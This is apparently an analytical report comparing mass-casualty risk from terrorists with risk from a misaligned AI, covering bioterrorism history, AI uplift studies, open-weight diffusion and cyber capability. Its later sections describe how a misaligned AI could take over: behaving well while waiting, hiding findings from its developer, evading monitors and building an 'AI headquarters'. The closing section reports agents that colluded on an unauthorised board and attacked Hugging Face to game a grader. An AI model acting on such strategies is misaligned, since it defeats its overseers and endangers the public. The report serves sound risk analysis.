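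The cult Aum Shinrikyo was a billion-dollar organisation but achieved little of what it wanted. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row, and point to a lack of hands-on knowledge, which biology seems to demand more than chemistry. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had no practical experience with bacteria. Olson adds that the cult attracted many educated professionals, but most were young and inexperienced, and it struggled to recruit biologists. It also tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers.

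*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes some of the cult's difficulties to unchecked fantasy, limits imposed by its ideology and a capricious leadership. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. They bought land in Australia to look for uranium, and took an interest in giant space mirrors that would focus the sun's rays. They went ahead with biological attacks without evidence that their material worked. One man reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards.

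Bleek thinks so many things went wrong that fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough. He also warns that a less inept group might do better. The cult kept trying after every failure, and for years it went unpunished. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one attempt, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The case shows two problems with the simple formula. First, q is not a fixed trait that some people are born with. The members joined a yoga and meditation group in search of meaning, and no survey in 1986 would have placed them in the apocalyptic residual. The organisation made them into killers over several years. Second, people inside such a group can still refuse. According to Olson, a member with a part in a planned attack on a subway station in March 1995 chose not to load the devices, so nothing happened. A lone attacker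 does not run that risk. Cheap tools that let one person do the work of a dozen would reduce the need for accomplices, who might lose their nerve or talk.

### What the record says about q

Other attempts at mass killing with biological weapons are very rare. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found few attacks, even counting attempts. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh caused 751 cases of food poisoning in Oregon, but they meant to make people ill for a while, and nobody died. The only successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which investigators attributed to a government weapons researcher.

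If the investigators were right, that researcher had the skill Aum lacked and used it with some restraint. Myhrvold points out that the sender disclosed in the letters what they contained and advised the recipients to get treatment. Myhrvold accepts the official account that the sender wanted to publicise the danger and attract money for vaccine research.

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites a 2022 estimate that bioterrorist attacks make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks in history, or one in 5,000. Most groups strongly prefer guns and bombs, which also usually kill more people. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft, and no terrorist attack since then has killed as many. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 400,000 times that death toll.

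These facts put a rough limit on q. Myhrvold proposes calling attacks that could kill 100,000 people or more "strategic", and no terrorist has ever killed that many at once. Suppose that a million people had been able to carry out such an attack throughout the last 40 years. If q were one in ten million, we would expect about four attacks, with about a 2 per cent chance of none. On that assumption, q is probably lower.

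But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed number of people able to carry out an attack. If only 10,000 people had been able to, the expected number of attacks would be 0.04, and we could infer almost nothing from the absence of any. The number is easy to overestimate. Aum, for example, looked capable on paper because it had money, laboratories and trained staff. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reviewed the research and found that whenever scholars study what would-be bioterrorists actually did, they end up describing how hard it was for them. The record therefore fits equally well a world in which almost nobody wants mass death and one in which quite a few people do but can't manage it. Cheap and easy technology would be harmless in the first world and disastrous in the second.

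### Why terrorists do less than they could

Difficulty can't fully explain why terrorists don't kill more people. They could already kill many more with weapons that need no laboratory, and mostly they don't try.

One reason is that most of them want something from the survivors, and they usually have families and supporters of their own. Myhrvold describes terrorists as using their victims to reach a larger audience, and a small attack that gets on television may serve that purpose. Even Aum often had practical aims. It attacked Matsumoto because three judges who were likely to rule against it in a property dispute lived there. Olson argues that the subway attack was not irrational either, because the cult had learned that the police were planning raids and tried to kill as many policemen as it could.

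Another reason is that one person or group seldom has all the qualities an attacker needs. The September 11 hijackers had patience and training (at least four had qualified as pilots), but they served an organisation with political goals. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had a doctorate in mathematics and kept up his campaign for almost two decades, but he hated advanced technology, built crude bombs and killed three people. Sumner's imagined successor would have to overcome that hatred before using AI or cheap manufacturing. The beliefs that made Aum's members want an apocalypse also led them to waste time on earthquake machines.

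Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to kill on the largest scale. If only one in a thousand of them has the competence and patience to succeed, that leaves eight. If a technology became so simple that one in ten could succeed, there would be 800, even if no more people wanted to kill. A reliable machine that follows a design file would work just as well for an owner with poor technical judgment, such as someone who believes in earthquake machines. Incompetence has protected us from people like Asahara so far. Easier tools would weaken that protection first, especially if AI could supply the missing expertise.

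Limited political aims might be a more likely motive, but that depends on the weapon. Someone who can aim a weapon at one city can use it for revenge, extortion or a war of independence. In Bostrom's story, hundreds of people who each destroy one city can bring down civilisation without any of them wanting to. A contagious disease is much harder to aim and may kill the attacker's own people, so it should appeal mainly to those who don't mind who dies. The deadliest weapons would then have fewer willing users than less deadly ones. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast pandemic attacks by estimating q from ordinary terrorism and multiplying it by the number of people who could release a pandemic. The result could be too high, but it could also be too low. Bostrom notes that hackers already attack city services for money, politics or curiosity. He expects far fewer people to be willing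 to use nuclear weapons, but some of the same motives might apply.

### Is destruction getting cheaper?

Myhrvold believes terrorists will eventually notice what they could do. For most of history, he argues, deadlier weapons took more industry to make. A steel sword took more effort than a bronze one, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Only rich states could kill on the largest scale, and their leaders risked losing their countries. He thinks deadlier weapons no longer require more industry, and that small groups will soon have weapons as destructive as any government's. The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses the word "omniviolence" for a world in which almost anyone can kill on a mass scale.

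Myhrvold gives several reasons to expect terrorists to use such weapons once they have them. Groups like al-Qaeda have ambitions as large as any state's and much less to fear from retaliation. Loose networks have no leader who can forbid an attack that would hurt the cause. Groups compete for attention, so each attack has to outdo the last. Finally, the smaller the group, the crazier its goals may be, which he calls the "craziness factor."

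Some of this has not held up. He wrote in 2013 that an optimist might give terrorists another decade before they exploded a nuclear bomb in an American city. Thirteen years later, that has not happened. Competition for attention also has not led terrorists to carry out a deadlier attack than September 11 in the 25 years since. His broader prediction, that within a few decades America would suffer an attack that made September 11 look trivial, could still come true.

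The economist Robin Hanson doubts the claim, made by many people in technology, that it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has "yet to see anyone show a data series" for any of these harms. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg found that an index of weapon lethality rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

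This argument is a serious problem for Myhrvold, who says the cost of killing has already fallen. But one of Hanson's readers pointed out that the argument overlooks theft, since a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to develop. The same would apply to a stolen design for a self-copying machine.

The lack of a trend is also weak evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet. In 1930 no chart of small-group violence could have shown whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames, and their history would contain no sign of a growing danger from arsonists. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone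 who understood enough chemistry could set the planet's surface alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark.

Nielsen offers this as a possibility and does not claim that it is true of our planet. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to discover something that makes the end of civilisation almost inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. He sees a range of positions between the two, and the fast case of the sceptics' dilemma requires one well towards the vulnerable end. Someone who shares Hanson's doubts can accept the arithmetic and still think that a billion people will never hold such a weapon.

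## How much AI helps a group that wants to cause mass deaths

The sceptics have more reason to fear terrorist groups if AI can help these groups overcome the kind of incompetence that held back Aum Shinrikyo. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. They usually give it as a ratio, so a group whose chance rises from 1 to 3 per cent has threefold uplift.

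Anyone planning an attack with a biological or chemical weapon has to know what to make, plan the work and troubleshoot the steps that fail. They also need hands-on laboratory skill, materials and some way to avoid detection. If they must get all six right, and success at one does not affect the others, their overall chance is a product:

P = p(knowledge) × p(planning) × p(troubleshooting) × p(hands-on skill) × p(materials) × p(avoiding detection)

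Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of managing each of knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, and a 30 per cent chance of managing each of the other three steps. It would succeed about once in 4,600 attempts. If AI raises just the first three chances, to 90 per cent each, the group's chance of success rises 91-fold, but only to about one in 50. How worrying this is depends on how many groups try. If a thousand groups each tried once, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 to about 20.

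Current models are good at providing knowledge and planning, and they can often work out why an experiment failed. They can describe a manual technique, but the user still has to practise it. They cannot supply equipment, and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA remain an obstacle. AI can help a group avoid detection by giving advice on secrecy, but it can also make the group easier to detect, because a company that hosts a model can search what its users typed.

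### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses, and expert virologists average about 22 per cent. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the experts. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58 per cent by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos 5, had scored 59 per cent, so the newest models may have stopped improving on this test.

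A high score does not establish that a novice can use the model's knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological expertise difficult problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. The paper calls this 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

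The novices had an advantage in that last comparison. They had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference (53 per cent with it, 58 per cent without). Much of AI's value on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not yet getting all the help the models could give.

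### What happened in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. None of the participants received protocols or technical training. Their tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that laboratories commonly work with.

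Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The largest gap in AI's favour was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

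Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either modestly hindering people or substantially helping them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

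In the same statistical model, AI makes people only 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence of tasks. If the gains on each task multiplied, three tasks at 1.42 each would make the whole sequence 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The gain is probably smaller in part because people who manage one task tend to manage the others too. If so, AI helps many people get further but doesn't enable many more to finish.

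In the earlier example, eight people worldwide both want to kill on the largest scale and are competent enough to succeed. If AI multiplied their number by the estimated 1.42, there would be about 11, or 21 at the top of the interval. To reach the 800 in that example, a tool would have to supply most of the missing competence, and mid-2025 chatbots fell far short of that.

### Why the trial does not settle the matter

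The trial was too small for how hard its tasks turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Forecasters also overestimated how many would finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology, whose forecasts came to 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

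The models have also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a collection, a problem people could solve entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed during the lab work.

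But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 tried a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded at the bench, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The higher figure may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure came from wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle vague questions better.

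More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive, and the models often failed at the thinking. Many people had expected AI to handle the thinking and the handiwork to remain a barrier for novices. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for two things. One is routine skill, such as measuring liquids or following a protocol in order, which takes days to months to learn. The other is the judgement to diagnose a problem that nobody has documented, which takes years. The paper argues that the simplest misuse requires only routine skill, so inexperience offers weak protection.

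They are right to separate the two, though the trial gives some reason to doubt that routine skills combine easily into a finished project. More than 90 per cent of participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy. A real group would also have to find its own materials and set up its own equipment, steps the trial left out. But it might have years instead of weeks, better models and a member with laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

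### What Anthropic concluded

Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) summarises two tests by Anthropic. In 2024 the company found no evidence that Claude helped people with basic biological procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic then strengthened the model's safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had a basic scientific education.

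Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, although it called this a conservative choice and said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

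The evidence for that second judgement came largely from small panels of experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Nobody rated it at the level of a world-leading expert. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. People who knew enough to challenge it caught such errors, but others carried them forward. Like Aum's overconfident staff, a group without good judgement could therefore spend months on a plan that could not work.

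In another, less reassuring exercise by Anthropic, teams of biologists, each helped by a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Some teams included experts on plant disease and others did not, and graders could not reliably distinguish the two groups' work. An AI that helps generalists make up for missing expertise on a benign task like this might also do so on a harmful one.

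Anthropic made these judgements about a product it sells, using thresholds it wrote itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in November that the next version had not reached CB-2 either, but he complained that such decisions come down to "vibes" and that Anthropic should specify what result would change its mind. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, is less worried. Enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek account of the newspaper's reporting, quotes him as calling the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. Endy and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic treats the model as dangerous on the grounds that it cannot rule out serious help from the model, whereas Endy is estimating how much help chatbots actually give.

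### How capability spreads

Most people use the strongest models through the company that built them, which can make the models harder for terrorists to misuse. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers check questions and answers and block suspicious ones. The company can also ban users and reserve its most permissive version for people it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

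These defences have gaps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than asking for a weapon, and the models dated from 2025, which makes the result less alarming. A company can also leave a gap itself. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that for 11 months Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with its contractors.

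Monitoring catches some people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). According to Enikos.gr, some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. If so, those users had training and institutional support, and were not the terrorists this report is about. AI may at first help such people more than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer and already have a laboratory.

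Most of these controls do not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can remove much of that behaviour with further training. No classifier checks the conversation unless the user installs one. The developer cannot see how the model is used, ban the user or recall the copies.

So the protection that hosted models offer lasts only until open ones catch up. Edwards and Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a related gap, between American and Chinese models, as generally six to 12 months. With a lag of four to 12 months, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4, released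 in May 2025, between September 2025 and May 2026. They would match Mythos 5.1 between January and September 2027.

Those dates depend on the assumption that dangerous skills spread at the same rate as general ability. Developers might slow the spread of dangerous skills by leaving hazardous material out of a model's training data. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, could speed it up. Amodei worries that the copy may inherit dangerous abilities without the restraints, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Thieves could also spread dangerous skills by stealing a model's parameters. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the parameters better.

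Specialised biology models may spread even more easily because they can be small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford and the Arc Institute in which models trained on genetic sequences designed complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, not people. Sixteen of the designs worked, though the researchers had the skill to build and test them. Still, a relatively lightweight model was enough for the design, so limits on the largest computers would not necessarily prevent others from doing similar work.

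### Cyberattack, where skill is nearly the only barrier

An attacker who targets computers needs no pathogen, factory or laboratory. He can test an attack on his own copy of the software, often within minutes, and he loses almost nothing if it fails. Materials and hands-on skill, two of the six factors in the formula, hardly matter here, so an AI that supplies knowledge, planning and troubleshooting supplies most of what he lacks.

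Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's tests. An unnamed security firm said that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found. These figures come from Anthropic, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also reported that the new version roughly doubled its discovery measures compared with the previous one.

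Mozilla was using the model to repair Firefox. Owners can fix the same flaws that attackers could exploit, and Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. When these skills become easier to acquire, defenders get them too, and AI companies can give defenders the best models first. But defenders still have to find and repair many weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one, and some owners never install the repairs. An AI agent acting without permission could use the same skills as a criminal.

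Software is a partial test of the fast case, since copying and changing it is already fast and cheap. So far this has not given terrorists the power to kill on a mass scale. A hacker who wanted to do so would have to reach a physical system, such as a power grid or water supply, and control it long enough for many people to die. Terrorists could still use cyberattacks to steal a model's parameters or a weapon's design for a larger plan. Cyberattacks would become far more dangerous if networked machines could manufacture almost anything, because an attacker with a stolen password might then be able to make whatever the machines' owner could.

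### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, for example, while DNA is right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, these molecules would all have the opposite handedness. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that some scientists fear such a bacterium because it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If it also grew outside the laboratory, it could spread through whole ecosystems.

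Nobody has made a mirror organism that can reproduce, though researchers have built mirror versions of DNA, proteins and parts of the machinery that cells use, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In December 2024, more than 30 scientists from ten countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that some of these scientists had been leaders in the effort to create mirror life. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal, according to Think Global Health.

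Not everyone thinks the danger is so great. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, thought the warning had neglected how the immune system might respond and how many existing drugs might work. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first making one, so scientists have to settle much of this disagreement by testing the bacterium's parts separately.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. AI might bring that date forward, but it faces the problem Lee raised about new technologies. Few data exist on mirror molecules, so current models predict their behaviour poorly, and researchers would need many experiments to improve the models. A terrorist is unlikely to be the first to make a mirror bacterium. Making one would be the kind of novel project that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold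 concerns, and far beyond the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Biological work can be expensive for years and then suddenly become cheap. The first mirror bacterium, for example, might take a large team many years to make, but it would then copy itself. If it could live on ordinary nutrients, anyone who obtained a sample could grow more at little cost. The number of people able to misuse it might jump from a few dozen specialists to everyone who could buy, steal or reproduce their work.

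Like a contagious disease, a mirror bacterium would appeal mainly to the few groups with apocalyptic aims, and a single release might be enough for them. Voluntary restraint can work while only a few laboratories are able to make one, because those scientists know one another and most of them don't want to die. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler and increase "the range of actors" who might try it, according to BBC Science Focus. Researchers writing in Think Global Health doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person once the technology exists, so they want governments to turn the scientists' restraint into binding policy before then.

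## What a misaligned AI could do with the same physical tools

Terrorists can rent a workshop, move equipment and mix chemicals themselves, although they may do it badly, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did. A capable AI might know far more than they do but be unable to do this physical work itself, so it would have to hire, persuade or deceive people, or take control of machines.

Fast, cheap manufacturing would help both terrorists and a misaligned AI with physical work, but it would help the AI more. Suppose terrorists have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at the hands-on part of a plan, while an AI that relies on hired strangers has a 5 per cent chance. If a machine that follows a design file raises both figures to 90 per cent, terrorists become three times as likely to succeed at this step and the AI 18 times as likely. These numbers are only illustrative, but the AI gains more whenever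 it starts with a lower chance than the terrorists and the machine raises both to the same level.

### Advantages over human attackers

Karnofsky's essay at Cold Takes sets aside why AI systems might attack humanity and asks whether they could win. He imagines a first human-level system in about 2036 that takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it would then be enough for

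10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work,

or about 300 million years. Its developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 100 times as many as there are people in the American armed forces. If Karnofsky is wrong by a factor of a thousand, that still leaves about 300,000 copies. Only about a dozen people in Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes.

Any human recruit might also back out, as one of Aum's members did in March 1995. Copies of the same model will tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one goes along with a plan, nearly all of them may. This could also work in our favour, because if training makes the model refuse, almost every copy will refuse. A million copies are therefore closer to one person whose decision counts a million times than to the million independent people in the earlier formula.

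Aum lacked experienced biologists. A sufficiently capable AI could be a biologist, an engineer and an accountant at once, and each new copy would start work fully trained. Anthropic's panels of experts found that present models are not that good. But an AI that capable would benefit more from fast manufacturing than any human team would, because slow experiments would no longer hold back its fast thinking.

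A misaligned AI could also wait until it had a real chance of winning. Karnofsky compares misaligned AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids attacking the government while it expects to lose. In the meantime, the AIs behave well, and their owners reward them with more computers and responsibility. If a terrorist group waits for decades, its members grow old and it may run out of money.

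Finally, an AI doesn't eat or breathe. Most terrorists have reason to avoid using contagious diseases, but these are among the weapons an AI could most easily survive, as long as its electricity stayed on.

An AI is at a great disadvantage because its developer can record nearly everything it does. After some of its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Police can't search the private thoughts of would-be terrorists this way. But the search depends on how well the monitor works. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify it as a simulation.

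An AI that wanted to escape such scrutiny would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where it could run servers and factories without interference. It might recruit people to rent the property for it, so that everything officially belonged to humans. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The obstacles that Lee expects to stop such a project would be much smaller in the fast case.

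### Everyone else's AI

Lee thinks stories like this leave out the AI that everyone else would have. In Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he points out that chess software can beat any human, but a human player with her own chess software has a much more even match. Similarly, someone who noticed a chatbot trying to take over the world could ask another chatbot how to stop it.

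He also expects companies to keep running many separate copies for different customers. A single AI could not use all the world's computers efficiently, just as 60 men cannot dig a hole in one second even if one man can dig it in 60. Dividing the computers among many copies would earn more money and limit how much power any one copy could gain.

Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new weapons. He thinks it fails if the AIs have goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate with one another, because the outcome then depends on the total numbers and resources of humans and AIs, however many companies own the AIs. An AI meant to defend us helps only if it is trying to do so. When a few companies train their systems in similar ways, or on one another's outputs, many of those systems could share the same flaw.

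Lee's world of many obedient AIs would also help terrorists, because someone like Asahara would have a superhuman assistant just as everyone else would. The sceptics' ranking is most plausible in this world, since takeover is unlikely while a huge number of people have the means to kill. But this scenario depends on nearly all the AIs doing what their users want.

Another problem, raised by one of Lee's readers, is that companies and armies that let AI make decisions may beat those that wait for human approval. In the essay, Lee answers a similar argument by the writer Gwern Branwen. He says a self-driving car has to steer without asking permission, but its passenger can still choose the destination. People can likewise keep the big strategic choices, he argues. Fast manufacturing would make it harder to keep them. If a factory doubled its equipment every week, a board that met every four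 weeks would find 16 times as much equipment at each meeting as at the one before.

### Who has the technology first

If an AI invents the machines, it will know how they work before anyone else. Its developer will probably learn next, followed by governments and large customers, then thieves, and eventually the public. A misaligned AI might not tell its developer everything it had found. Karnofsky describes systems that appear to be working hard for a company while using its servers for their own purposes.

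A head start is a bigger advantage when the technology grows faster. One estimate puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose terrorists obtain a self-copying factory that much later, 17 weeks after the AI that designed it, and both start with the same amount of equipment. On the day the terrorists begin, the AI will have 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much equipment as they do if it doubles every week, but only about 25 per cent more if it doubles every year. Shortages of energy and materials would reduce the first figure, but the head start would still matter unless they reduced it enormously.

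This calculation assumes the AI can use the machines without its developer noticing or objecting. If the developer stays in control, the developer has the head start and could use it to prepare defences.

The sceptics' claim is therefore strongest if the technology spreads before a misaligned AI can act. People might invent it with the help of AI systems far too weak to take over. Biology is the closest example, because its tools are already in many laboratories and a living sample can copy itself. Alternatively, the first AIs with access to the technology might be well behaved or well guarded, and a misaligned one might appear only after the technology was widespread.

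Terrorists could attack years before a misaligned AI does, even if they got the technology later. Someone who is willing to die may accept very poor odds. An AI that gets caught could lose everything, so it has a reason to wait until it is almost certain to win. But waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developer might retrain it or replace it with a successor that has different goals. Terrorists might also destroy the power grid it runs on, which gives it a reason to stop them or to act before they do.

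### What a takeover has to leave working

Unlike a terrorist who wants civilisation to collapse, an AI trying to keep running needs electricity, cooling, replacement chips, and people or robots to make repairs. If it killed everyone today, it would soon shut down as power stations ran out of fuel and broke down with nobody to repair them.

This dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom. An AI that could not yet replace its human workers might still seize power and force them to keep working. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

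An AI would not have to replace the whole economy to survive. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses one kilowatt, including cooling. On Karnofsky's figures, the chip could run ten copies of a human-level AI. Ten thousand copies would need 1,000 chips and one megawatt. With enough batteries for the night, 2.5 hectares of solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre could supply that power. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

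The chips would wear out, but probably not all at once. If 10 per cent failed each year, 35 per cent would still work after ten years and 12 per cent after 20. An AI with a good stock of hardware might therefore have years to build its own chip industry. This makes the dispute about supply chains less important, because the AI could stop depending on people without already having a complete industry, provided that no survivors could interfere and its machines could build one before the old chips ran out.

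No AI today could run a mine, a chip plant and a repair crew without people, but fast, cheap manufacturing would make that possible. If machines could make solar panels, robots and eventually chips from local materials, a misaligned AI would lose its main practical reason to keep us alive. The same machines would also make terrorists more dangerous by supplying them with weapons. The sceptics count only the effect on terrorists, so they unfairly compare terrorists who have these machines with an AI that doesn't.

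The need for infrastructure offers no protection against some dangerous AIs. The system that Nintil imagines, whose goal is to make Earth inhospitable to life, could cause collapse and do nothing more, just as a terrorist could. So could a system that recklessly pursued a short task without considering its power supply.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents repeatedly attacked real computer systems without permission in 2026, though nothing that happened that year resembled a takeover. The largest case began in early July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files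 on it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked.

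Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They soon worked out the answers by forbidden means, but believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not read transcripts, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

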